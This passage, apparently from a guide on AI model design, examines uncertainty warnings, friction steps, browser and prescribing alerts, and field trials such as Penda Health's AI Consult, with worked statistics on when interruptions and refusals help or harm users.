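The table gives the ratio needed when half of the flagged answers are right.

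| What the user does after a refusal | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a weaker chatbot, which is right 40% of the time and wrong 60% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Guesses, and is right 30% of the time, wrong 30%, and otherwise does nothing | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Does nothing | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Asks a free expert, who is right 95% of the time | 19 | 19 | 19 |

The confidence displays and the disclaimer produced ratios between about 1.4 and 1.6. Ratios of that size are high enough to make answering better than declining when users would otherwise turn to a worse source, or when a wrong action does little more harm than a right one does good. They are far too low when doing nothing is safe and errors are serious, or when an expert is available. The ratios come from all the answers in each experiment, and people may find it harder to tell right from wrong among the answers that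 a system marks as doubtful.

A warning also has to work better than showing the answer without one. If people would follow the same ratio of right to wrong flagged answers without the warning, the warning only makes them reject more of both. In the medical experiment, people who saw no uncertainty information did as well as any other group.

A warning is most likely to help users who already know something about the question. An experienced programmer may recognise that a flagged line of code is wrong, and a trained health worker may remember the vaccination schedule. When the user's knowledge could settle the doubt, the warning should name the doubtful point, because a general warning that the answer may be wrong gives them nothing to compare with what they know.

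The person with the headache has this kind of knowledge, since they can usually remember when they took the first tablet, even if they would never read the packet. The assistant could tell them that a second 500 mg tablet is within the label's limits only if they have taken no more than one tablet in the past six hours and no more than five that day. Someone on a blood thinner who asks about ibuprofen has no such fact to supply, so if the assistant is uncertain of its answer, it should decline to answer.

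## Adding friction before the answer or the action

Users can read a warning and ignore it, but friction makes them do something before they continue, such as write a reason, wait, or click through a second screen. Designers can add friction to any product, unlike the payments that made people more careful in Shaw and Nave's experiment. Many users won't use the pause to check the answer, though designers often hope they will, so the step has to help people who never look anything up.

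Adding friction can work in three ways. It can get people to use what they already know before they see the AI's answer or act on it. It can make the AI less convenient, so that people rely more on themselves. Or it can make the safe action easier than the risky one.

| Form of friction | What the user has to do | How it might help without a check |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Give their own answer before seeing the AI's | Draws out their own judgement |
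| Ask to see | Click a button to see the AI's answer | Reduces use of the AI, because some people never click |
| Wait | Sit through a delay | Gives them time to form a view, or a reason to go without the AI |
| Justify | Write a reason for accepting or rejecting the answer | Draws out their own judgement |
| Unlock by effort | Do part of the task before the AI will do the rest | Draws out their own judgement and reduces use of the AI |
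| Confirm | Get past a message before acting | Makes the safe action easier, if stopping takes less effort than going on |
| Hard stop | Get someone else to allow the action | Leaves the safe action as the only quick one |

Friction helps only under certain conditions. Drawing out people's judgement works only if they know something relevant. The person with the headache does, but the person on a blood thinner may not. Reducing use of the AI helps only on questions that people answer better without it. To make the safe action easy, a designer has to know which action is safe.

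### The experiment with meals

Later work on friction usually starts from an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then choose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

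Two designs showed the AI's suggestion immediately with an explanation, and one of these added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Of three "forcing" designs, one made people answer before seeing the suggestion, one made them click to see it, and one made them wait 30 seconds for it. A sixth version had no AI. Each participant used two designs, chosen at random.

| Result | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
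|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently", out of 5 | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs found the right ingredient about three times as often as people given only an explanation, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Forcing made almost no difference to accuracy across all the meals, so it must have made people less accurate when the AI was right.

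That loss can be roughly estimated from the averages. With a quarter of the suggestions wrong, people must have found the right ingredient on about 72% of the meals with correct suggestions when they saw the explanation at once, and on about 67% with forcing. Buçinca and colleagues did not test this difference, and rounding makes it approximate. If the difference is real, forcing has no net effect on the number of right decisions when about a fifth of the suggestions are wrong. At the 9% error rate of Google's summaries in Oumi's test, forcing would lead to nearly three fewer right decisions in every hundred.

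The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment therefore can't show whether people benefited from forming their own answer or just from not seeing the AI's answer straight away.

People found the forcing designs more complex, but the small differences in trust and liking could be due to chance. People who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, did worse when the AI was wrong, which is better evidence that liking and performance conflict.

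Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 29% among people high in this trait and from 9% to 26% among people low in it. But only the high group improved significantly at the full task of finding both the ingredient and its best replacement, going from 2% to 11% while the low group went from 3% to 6%. Forcing seems to have made both groups look at the plate again, and then to have helped mainly those willing to keep thinking.

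### Giving a reason

Requiring users to write a reason has produced the clearest improvement in decisions so far. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this in a university data science course. Students spent 20 minutes drafting a proposal for a data analysis. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 suggest four sound revisions and four flawed ones to each draft. The four flaws were an invented or misapplied theory, an irrelevant data source, a false conclusion drawn from possible results, and a structure unsuited to a proposal.

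The main comparison covered 129 students. Half accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, and the other half also had to write a brief reason. Writing reasons cut acceptance of flawed suggestions from 65% to 41%. Acceptance of sound suggestions went from 81% to 86%, a difference that could be due to chance. The follow ratio rose from about 1.2 to 2.1, higher than with any of the confidence displays.

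The students often gave weak reasons for their decisions. They justified accepting flawed suggestions with phrases such as "worth adding", and some gave the same reason for rejecting every flawed one. Their reasons were best for the false conclusion, where most of those who rejected it identified the error in logic. For the irrelevant data and the unsuitable structure, many said only that the change was unnecessary. Some students may have rejected bad advice without seeing what was wrong with it, and doing so habitually could lead them to reject good advice elsewhere.

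It probably helped that the students in the experiment had just written the drafts, so they could judge whether a suggestion fitted. It probably also helped that they had to give a reason whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion. If only acceptance had required a reason, rejecting everything would have been the quickest way to finish.

The effects were less certain when the question was less direct. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied AI plans, the lists of steps that some assistants propose before starting a long task. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a finished draft, and planted an error, such as a missing step, in three of the plans. One group had to say what the AI had assumed at a given step. Another had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".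 Everyone then wrote feedback on the work, and the researchers recorded who had noticed the errors.

People who answered the question about assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who imagined a failed step missed the most. Those two groups differed significantly, but neither differed significantly from the group that just clicked "Proceed". In a second analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, the question about assumptions instead more than halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with clicking "Proceed". People also appear more accurate on the faulty plans in this analysis, but less accurate on them in the simple averages. One of the two analyses may have the sign of the outcome reversed. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is not good evidence that either question helps.

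People rated the two questions together as more helpful than either one alone, although answering both did not significantly improve their accuracy, so ratings alone would not show whether the questions work. Ghosh and colleagues recorded judgements about a draft, which are closer to decisions than helpfulness ratings are, but no participant had to use the draft.

### Starting the work first

In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of effort and delay. They had 398 people write an essay on the four-day working week using four short evidence summaries. One group had no AI, and another could ask a chatbot to write for them from the start. A third group began with a tutoring version of the chatbot, which would write text for them only after their own draft contained a position and a supporting claim. Each person in a fourth group gained access to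 chatbot writing at the same time as a matched member of the third group, regardless of their own progress.

Afterwards, everyone worked without AI help to judge eight AI-written passages about the same evidence, four of which were flawed. Overall accuracy ranged from 62% to 66% across the groups, with no significant differences. People who had earned access to the chatbot spotted and correctly classified 44% of the flaws, compared with 38% for people who had it from the start and 45% for people who got it late without having to earn it. These differences could also be due to chance.

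People who had to earn access to the AI spent almost five minutes longer writing than people with the ordinary chatbot, and almost five minutes less judging the passages. They also sent the AI more than twice as many messages, while text copied from it made up 27% of their essays, compared with 47% in the ordinary chatbot group. The figure was 25% in the group with delayed access, so waiting seems to have reduced copying as much as effort did.

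The comparison between effort and delay is weaker than the design suggests. The researchers recruited the delayed group separately, after the others, so assignment to it was not random. Of its 94 members, 34 finished without receiving the feature, 14 of them because of a faulty timer. The delayed group also judged the passages more slowly than people who had earned access, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

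A smaller study measured how friction feels to users and what burdens it adds, but not whether it helps them decide better. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026), 24 people wrote short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot, with no AI, and with six versions of the chatbot that added friction. One required a prompt of at least 20 words and replied with about half as many. One asked for the user's own attempt before it answered, one gave a single sentence at a time, and one replied only with questions. The other two blurred or covered the reply. In one of these, the user had to hold down four keys to read it, and in the other, the user had to move a slider that revealed it for 15 seconds.

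All six awkward versions made people feel that the writing was more their own, but they also increased workload and frustration. People remembered much more of what they had written with the version that only asked questions than with the ordinary chatbot (scores of about 0.78 and 0.38 out of 1). But all six took longer, on average, than writing the paragraph without AI. If friction adds more time than the assistant saves, a sensible user will stop using the assistant. The extra time may be fine for a student learning to write, but it defeats the purpose for someone who came for an answer.

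### Making the safe action easy

Web browsers provide the largest body of evidence on friction in ordinary use. When a browser flags a site as possibly dangerous, it covers the page with a warning, and the user must choose to leave or continue. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million of these warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fake sites, and past a quarter of Chrome's. So most people stopped, and many of them probably could not check whether the browser was right.

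Chrome did much worse with another warning, which appears when the browser can't confirm that the connection to a site is private. Its users turned back only about 30% of the time, compared with nearly 70% for Firefox users. *Improving SSL Warnings*, by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, describes Google's attempt to fix this in 2014. The team rewrote the text in simple language and redesigned the page so that a bright blue button led back to safety and the link for going on appeared only after a click on "Advanced". They then compared versions of the warning on users of Chrome's test releases.

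| Version of the warning | Share of warnings at which users turned back |
|---|---|
| Old text, old design | 30.9% |
| New text, old design | 32.1% |
| New text, new design, grey background | 58.3% |
| New text, new design, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new design changed behaviour far more than it changed understanding. In surveys, 49% of people who saw the new text correctly identified the danger as someone reading their email, compared with 38% of those who saw the old text. But the question had only two options, so people could have scored 50% by guessing. With either text, 18% correctly answered what a hacker could see if they ignored a warning on a bank's site. The new text barely changed what people did when it was used without the new design.

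Designers can use a well-placed button to help users who don't read a warning carefully or reason about it at all. Half of Chrome users' decisions about these warnings took 2.1 seconds or less, which is little time to read an explanation but enough to press the obvious button. By contrast, the designs that made people reason about AI advice helped only to the extent that people reasoned.

Turning back is sometimes the wrong decision, because badly configured sites set off the same warning as attacks. Felt and colleagues could not tell the two apart. If 1% of the warnings are real and the redesign turns people back equally often from attacks and false alarms, it improves decisions overall only when an attack does more than 99 times as much harm as a needlessly abandoned visit. That is plausible for a banking site but doubtful for a recipe site. Some users who turned back may also have opened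 the site in another browser, which Chrome's data would count as a success.

When one option is clearly safer, an assistant can also make that option prominent and put the riskier one behind an extra click. If it drafts an email to a client and is unsure of a price, the prominent button can save the draft with the price left blank, while sending it with the doubtful figure takes an extra click. If someone asks about taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner, the prominent button can ring a pharmacy helpline. These uses extend the browser findings, and a team would have to test them. The approach doesn't suit a question where neither option is safe, such as whether to take a missed epilepsy tablet.

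### Blocking the action

A hard stop goes further and prevents the action unless the user gets permission. Penn Medicine describes a trial in which Brian Strom and colleagues tested a near-hard stop on prescriptions that combined warfarin, a blood thinner, with a particular antibiotic. The two drugs can be dangerous together, and a clinician who still wanted both usually had to call the pharmacy. Starting in August 2006, the trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to this alert or to standard practice.

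Clinicians who received the hard-stop alert held off ordering the second drug for at least ten minutes after 57.2% of 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of 148 under standard practice. Few designs in this field have changed behaviour as much. But the university's review board ended the trial early, after six months, because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately, two with the antibiotic and two with warfarin.

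Penn Medicine reports that none of the four was harmed, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the alert "actually hurt people". Whether or not anyone was harmed, the system hindered clinicians who were right to want both drugs.

If the clinicians with the hard stop had responded at the same rate as the others, they would have dropped the second drug in response to about 26 alerts instead of 111. The hard stop therefore prevented about 85 more of these orders, or about 21 for each patient whose treatment was delayed. Whether this was worth the delays depends on how much harm the 85 orders would have done, which the trial did not measure. Some of those patients would have come to no harm, since doctors can watch for the effects of a risky combination. Counting only the prevented orders would have left out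 the delays and made the hard stop look like a clear success.

A hard stop therefore needs someone on duty who can approve an exception within minutes, and a count of the correct actions it blocks. A company that can provide neither should use a weaker measure.

### Habituation and workarounds

People who repeatedly meet the same obstacle often learn to get past it without thinking, which is called habituation. This is one reason to doubt results from a single session, where every obstacle is new. In Skitka's flight simulation, showing the word "Verify" beside every instruction did not reduce errors. A step that appears with every answer can easily become just as routine.

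Chrome's redesigned warning is the best evidence that habituation isn't inevitable. After its full release, users turned back at 62% of warnings, up from 37%, and the rate was still 61% several months later. Most users saw no more than one of these warnings a month, so they probably had little chance to get used to them. Designers can't expect the same result from an assistant that interrupts someone ten times a day.

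Users also find ways around friction. In Chen and Gero's study, one participant met the 20-word minimum by typing strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. In Tao and colleagues' study, about 16% of the students who had to write reasons still accepted all eight suggestions, and spent less than half as long on the task as the others. A designer can reject repeated letters, but no rule can reliably detect whether a user has thought about a short reason.

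The simplest way for users to avoid friction is to stop using the assistant. The experiments on AI advice did not account for this, since participants had to finish the task to get paid or take part in the class. Friction that drives users to a less accurate chatbot does harm, as a refusal can, even if everyone who stays makes better decisions.

Friction may drive away the users it was meant to help. Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026), in *Drag or Traction*, watched six designers come up with product ideas using an AI tool that hid every second word, released its text slowly or replied in metaphors. One designer, who copied the AI's ideas word for word when the tool had no such obstacles, rejected all three as annoying. Another, who avoided using AI until she had sketched something herself, fitted them into her usual way of working. Kocaballi and colleagues concluded that the users who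 most need friction are the least likely to accept it.

A study of six people can suggest this pattern but not establish it. Everyone met the obstacles in the same order, so tiredness may explain why one participant gave up on the metaphors, which came last. The task also had no wrong answers. Still, the pattern fits Buçinca and colleagues' finding that people who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. It also raises a problem for the paper's recommendation to let users turn friction off. Kocaballi and colleagues recommend this because people abandon tools that trap them, but if the users who copy everything are the first to turn friction off, it will mostly slow down people who were already careful.

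### Interrupting rarely

The best response to habituation is to interrupt less often, because a rare interruption tells the user that the case is unusual. CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue* reports that Akhawe and Felt advise designers to limit the number of alerts people see. In the trial of the prescribing alert, about 4% of prescriptions for the two drugs (342 of some 8,826) set off an alert.

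An interruption has to depend on the stakes as well as the system's confidence if it is to be both rare and useful. An assistant might be equally unsure about the year a film came out and about a child's dose of ibuprofen, but only the second question justifies a delay. A reasonable opt-out rule would also depend on the stakes, letting users turn off friction when a mistake would cause only a small loss to themselves, but not when it could cause lasting harm or affect someone else.

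The timing of friction should also suit the harm. Friction before the answer slows down everyone who asks, including people who are only curious. Friction before the action affects only people about to act, but it requires the assistant to be involved at that moment, as when it sends an email or places an order itself. The assistant usually isn't involved when someone swallows a tablet, so for medical questions the friction has to come before the answer.

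The step should also ask for information that improves the answer, such as the time and size of earlier doses. Even a user who enters those details without thinking gets a better answer, provided the details are correct.

### Budgeting friction

Before adding a step, a designer can compare the errors it is likely to stop with what it costs. Let *p* be the share of the interrupted answers that are right. Let *s* be the drop in the share of wrong answers that people act on, and *b* the drop in the share of right ones. As before, *k* is the harm of a wrong action and *v* the value of the fallback. Let *t* be the time that one interruption takes, measured against the benefit of a right action. The step is worth adding when

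(1 − *p*) × *s* × (*k* + *v*) > *p* × *b* × (1 − *v*) + *t*.

The left side is the benefit of the errors stopped. The right side adds the right actions lost to the time spent.

In the same 1,000-question system, the added step could be a written reason. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, written reasons lowered acceptance of flawed suggestions by 24 percentage points and had no clear effect on acceptance of sound ones, so *s* is 0.24 and *b* is 0. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time for eight suggestions rose from 121 to 297 seconds, or by about 22 seconds per suggestion. The table shows what the step would do if it worked equally well in this system.

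| Where the step appears | Interruptions | Errors stopped | Interruptions per error stopped | Users' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 150 least certain answers | 150 | 18 | 8 | 55 minutes |
| The other 850 answers | 850 | 6 | 142 | 5.2 hours |

Suppose that *k* is 5, that a right action saves the user ten minutes, and that people who drop an answer do as well as they did after a refusal, so *v* is −1.2. Each interruption on the doubtful answers is then worth about four and a half minutes of the user's time and takes 22 seconds. On the other answers, an interruption is worth about 16 seconds, which is less than the time it takes.

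The right answers people drop because of the added step can matter more than the time it takes. If the step led people to drop 5% of right answers, it would still be worthwhile on the 150 doubtful ones, but it would do harm on the other 850 even if it took no time.

People will also tolerate only so many interruptions. If the system interrupted on the least certain 15% of answers, someone who asks ten questions a day would see about 45 interruptions a month, far more than the one or so a month that Chrome users saw. Nobody knows where between those figures people stop paying attention. A cautious team would set a low monthly limit, rank the possible interruptions by the left side of the rule minus the right, and show only the highest-ranked ones, up to that limit. With *k* set separately for each level of stakes, most of the interruptions shown will concern health, money or other people.

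The team should then measure *s* and *b* in its own product by planting harmless errors among right answers, and repeat the measurement after a few months. In this example, if no right answers were lost, the step on the doubtful answers would remain worthwhile until habituation had reduced *s* from 24 points to about two. A two-minute step would stop being worthwhile at about ten points. The team also needs to count the people who leave when they reach the step and find out what they do instead.

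Friction also has to work better than declining to answer. When half of the doubtful answers are right, the follow ratio of 2.1 from asking users to write down their reasons is high enough if *k* is 5 and users would otherwise guess. It is too low if *k* is 3 and users would otherwise safely do nothing, and far too low if they could ask an expert for free. If the person on a blood thinner can reach a pharmacist, the assistant should connect them to the pharmacist instead of asking them to explain why they believe its answer.

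## Testing a design in the field

A single-session experiment can't show what a design does in ordinary use. To find that out, a team has to give the design to a random half of its users and compare their decisions with those of the other half.

### Running the trial

Before anyone uses the new design, the team writes down the decision it will study and the outcome it will measure. For an assistant that answers questions about medicines, the decision might be whether to take another dose. A day after the question, the team asks the user what they did. A pharmacist who doesn't know which version the user had marks the result as a right action, a wrong action or inaction. The team should also fix *k*, the harm of a wrong action, in advance, so that nobody can later pick a value that favours the new design.

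The field test then randomises users rather than questions, because someone who gets the old version for one question and the new version for the next will carry habits between them. Users who work side by side may also learn from each other, so it can be safer to randomise whole sites.

For each question, the team logs what the system displayed, whether the user saw it and what the user did. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which part of this record was missing. AI Consult is a tool that reviews clinicians' notes in a network of Kenyan clinics. During its first month, an infant with low oxygen levels died after the tool had issued several alerts recommending oxygen. The software didn't yet record whether clinicians acknowledged alerts, so nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen them.

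The team can also run the new version silently for the control group. Korom and colleagues did this, logging the alerts that clinicians without the tool would have received. If the new design declines some questions, the log would show which of the control group's questions it would have declined. The team could then compare what the two groups did when they asked that kind of question. The comparison should use only each user's first question, because a user who has been refused may ask different questions afterwards.

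The trial has to run until users' habits settle. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that use of the first version of AI Consult, which clinicians had to click a button to use, rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. A one-month trial would have tested a tool that few clinicians were using. Over time, people can also learn to dismiss a warning they once read.

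Finally, the team counts the harm from refusals and delays. Everyone assigned to the new version stays in the count, including people who left after a refusal. Delays ended the trial of the hard stop on prescriptions. In the study of AI Consult by Korom and colleagues, the median visit took 16.4 minutes of a clinician's time with the tool and 13.0 without it. If longer visits make some patients give up waiting, a count of errors per visit will not include those patients.

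Someone outside the team should be able to stop the trial. An independent board had this power in the later trial of AI Consult, and it carried out an early safety review after the first 1,000 patients (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

### The trap of comparing non-checkers

A new design can change which users check the answers, so comparing only the users in each trial group who didn't check gives misleading results about how the design affects them.

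Suppose the new version adds a button that checks the answer. Each version has 1,000 users, and the table shows how many of them make the right decision.

| Users | Number | Right with old version | Right with new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 600 | 360 (60%) | 360 (60%) |
| Check only if there is a button | 200 | 160 (80%) | 180 (90%) |
| Check with either version | 200 | 180 (90%) | 180 (90%) |
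| Everyone | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 720 (72%) |
| Everyone who didn't check | – | 520 of 800 (65%) | 360 of 600 (60%) |

The button helps 20 people and harms nobody. But a team that compared only the people who didn't check would conclude that it had lowered the share of right decisions by five points. The button led 200 fairly capable people to start checking, so the people who still don't check do worse on average than the original non-checking group.

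The error can also make a bad change look good. If the team started with the button and removed it, decisions would get worse overall, from 72% right to 70%, but they would appear to improve among people who didn't check, from 60% to 65%.

Post-treatment bias comes from grouping people by something the treatment may have changed. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that the bias can be of any size and in either direction, and that a larger sample doesn't remove it. They reviewed 75 articles reporting experiments in three leading political science journals and found practices that risk this bias in 35 of them. A product team that looks only at "engaged users" takes the same risk, because the design being tested may have changed who engages.

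### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to classify users by what they did before the trial. The team uses a month of logs from the old version, or plants some harmless errors, to label each user as a checker or a non-checker, and keeps those labels even if people later change their habits. The new version can't have affected the labels, so comparing non-checkers between the trial's two groups is fair. Click logs miss checks that people make elsewhere, so some labels will be wrong, but mislabeling will be equally common in both groups.

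Asking people how often they check answers is riskier than using logs, because the question could easily make them check more. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, point out that a question asked before an experiment can change how people respond to the treatment. Some studies they cite found that such effects lasted for weeks. A team without logs should ask well before the trial starts, preferably among questions on other subjects.

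A second remedy is to report the effect on everyone assigned to each version, whatever they did. In the example, this gives the correct gain of two points. A team can use this result to decide whether to release the new version to the same mix of users, but it doesn't show who benefits. The people who never check gained nothing, and a team that saw only the two-point rise could easily assume that they had benefited too. The overall effect gets closer to the effect on people who never check as their share of users grows.

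The third remedy, *principal stratification*, sorts people into types by what they would do with each version. In the example, some would check the answers with neither version, some only with the new one, and some with both. Nobody can observe a person's type directly, because each person uses only one version, but randomisation makes the mix of types about the same in both groups.

If the button never stops anyone from checking, the 60% of users who don't check with the new version are people who never check, and 60% of them decide correctly. With the old version, 80% of users don't check, and 65% of them decide correctly. So three-quarters of this second group are people who never check, and the rest would have used the button.

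The team doesn't know how often potential button users are right with the old version. People who never check must be right 53% of the time with that version if potential button users are always right, and 87% if they are always wrong. So the new version may have raised the share of right decisions among people who never check by as much as 7 points or lowered it by as much as 27. The team needs more information to narrow that range. If earlier data showed that potential button users are right about 80% of the time, the team would correctly estimate that the new version had no effect on people who never check.

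In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) used the method in a trial with a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, who decided whether to release people after arrest. Court staff gave the judge a computer's risk scores when the case number was even and withheld them when it was odd. In the first 1,891 cases, the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The researchers used principal stratification to estimate effects for people at different levels of risk, even though nobody can observe what a person in jail would have done if released. They also tested how far their conclusions depended on an assumption the data could not confirm, as a product team using the method should.

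### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe after about three years of training. The first version of its AI Consult tool gave advice on request. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from 2024 in which a clinician had used the tool. In 62% of those visits, the clinician changed nothing in response to the advice. By the researchers' count, clinicians acted at least partly on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the helpful advice.

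That contrast is less alarming than it looks. The researchers audited the most serious cases and found that most of them were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the notes. A clinician can follow such advice by doing nothing, whereas following helpful advice usually requires a change.

Penda then rebuilt the tool to run in the background. It reviews the notes each time a clinician finishes a section and shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, or a red pop-up for a serious one. Clinicians can ignore the bell but must acknowledge the pop-up before they continue, though they don't have to change their plan.

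Korom and colleagues studied this version in 39,849 visits from January to April 2025. Penda had randomly given it to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from 5,666 visits. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Based on the published figures, roughly 29% of visits with the tool had diagnostic errors, compared with 35% without it, and 49% had treatment errors, compared with 57%. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

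At first, clinicians with the tool left serious concerns (red alerts) unresolved nearly as often as those without it, in 35–40% of visits. During the first month, the tool reduced treatment errors by only 4.3%, which could be chance. Penda then coached the clinicians who had the tool, had respected colleagues promote it, and told each clinician how they ranked against their peers. Penda also made the software faster and more reliable. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at 40% without it.

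The 2026 trial by Agweyu and colleagues measured patient outcomes. It randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought a patient back, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death.

| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Coaching or incentives to use the tool | Yes, after the first month | None added for the trial |
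| Diagnosis, judged from notes | 16% fewer errors | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high |
| Treatment, judged from notes | 13% fewer errors | Odds of an appropriate plan 1.71 times as high |
| Patients, with and without the tool | 3.8% and 4.3% not feeling better after eight days | 2.2% and 2.0% with treatment failure |
| Median time per visit, with and without the tool | 16.4 and 13.0 minutes | 11 minutes in both groups |

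Neither difference in patients' outcomes was statistically significant.

Physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts from the 2026 trial and rated 91.8% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Clinicians therefore often left sound advice at least partly unused.

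### How the results fit together

The raw failure rate was 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it, but these rates aren't directly comparable because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 90 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 585 saw one without it. At another, 1,088 saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial establishes neither harm nor benefit. The "23% decrease in treatment failures" reported in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) is this adjusted figure, not a fall in the raw rate.

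Notes can also improve while outcomes barely change, because errors are common in primary care and treatment failures are rare. Many patients have infections that clear up whatever the clinician does. Suppose 57% of visits involve a treatment error, as in the 2025 study, and 2% end in failure. Even if an error caused every failure, only 3.5% of errors would lead to one. Preventing treatment errors in 7.2% of visits would then lower the failure rate from 2% to about 1.75%. Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a benefit of this size. The benefit could be larger if the tool mainly prevented the most dangerous errors.

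Part of the improvement may also reflect fuller notes rather than better care. The reviewing physicians judged care from the notes, and by the end of the 2025 study clinicians with the tool were writing about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for the others. If a clinician without the tool gave the right advice but didn't write it down, a reviewer could have wrongly counted an error.

The comparison group may also have benefited from the tool. Clinicians across the network had been able to use the first version in 2024, and the 2026 trial began four days after the 2025 study ended. Any lessons clinicians had already learned would have narrowed the gap between the groups. One clinician in the 2025 study mentioned a "ripple effect on non users of AI", which suggests that colleagues were picking up better habits from each other.

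### How many people a trial needs

A standard approximation gives the number of people required in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level:

*n* = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the average of the two rates the team expects, and *d* is the difference between them. To detect a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.6%, *p* is 0.018 and *d* is 0.004, so

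*n* = 16 × 0.018 × 0.982 / 0.004² ≈ 17,700.

Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% requires only about 2,400 people per group, because *d* is two and a half times as large and the formula divides by its square.

These figures assume that each patient provides independent information. Patients of the same clinician have somewhat similar outcomes, so each additional patient adds less information. To allow for this, the team multiplies *n* by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of patients per clinician and *r* is the correlation between their outcomes. The 2026 trial had about 94 patients per clinician. With a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 93 × 0.01 = 1.93, and the trial would need about 34,100 patients in each group. The two groups together would need about 726 clinicians, seven times as many as took part.

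Recruiting more patients per clinician is a poor substitute for recruiting more clinicians. With the same correlation, 94 patients of one clinician provide as much information as 49 independent patients, and 188 provide as much as 66. However many patients a clinician sees, they never provide more information than 100 independent patients would.

In the NPR story that Michigan Public carried, Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Few teams could run such a trial. Detecting the fall in treatment errors from 57% to 49% takes about 770 visits per group, before the allowance for clinicians. The smaller sample is a strong reason to use decisions as the main outcome, as long as the team records what people did and not only what they wrote. The team can still watch for rare harms, but it shouldn't treat their absence in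 a small trial as proof of safety.

### Signs of a wrong measure

Several patterns in a trial's results should make a team doubt its choice of outcome or comparison.

- The outcome rewards doing what the tool asks for. Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the notes, and it found a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, against 12.7% according to physicians. One OpenAI model had influenced the notes that another was grading.
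- People seem more satisfied after worse decisions. Penda's patients looked for care elsewhere after 7.9% of visits in which they had received an inappropriate medicine, and after 12.3% of visits in which every medicine was appropriate. A team that counted patients who stayed away from other clinics as successes would have rewarded bad prescribing.
- Users praise the tool but outcomes barely move. All the clinicians with AI Consult who answered a survey in 2025 said it improved their care, though more than a third of those with the tool didn't reply.
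- The effect is much larger in a subgroup that formed during the trial. In visits with a red alert about the diagnosis, the reduction in diagnostic errors was 31.5%, about twice the overall figure. But the share of visits that began with a red alert of any kind fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at 45–50% among the others. The two groups' red-alert visits were therefore no longer the same kind of visit, and the 31.5% could be too high or too low.
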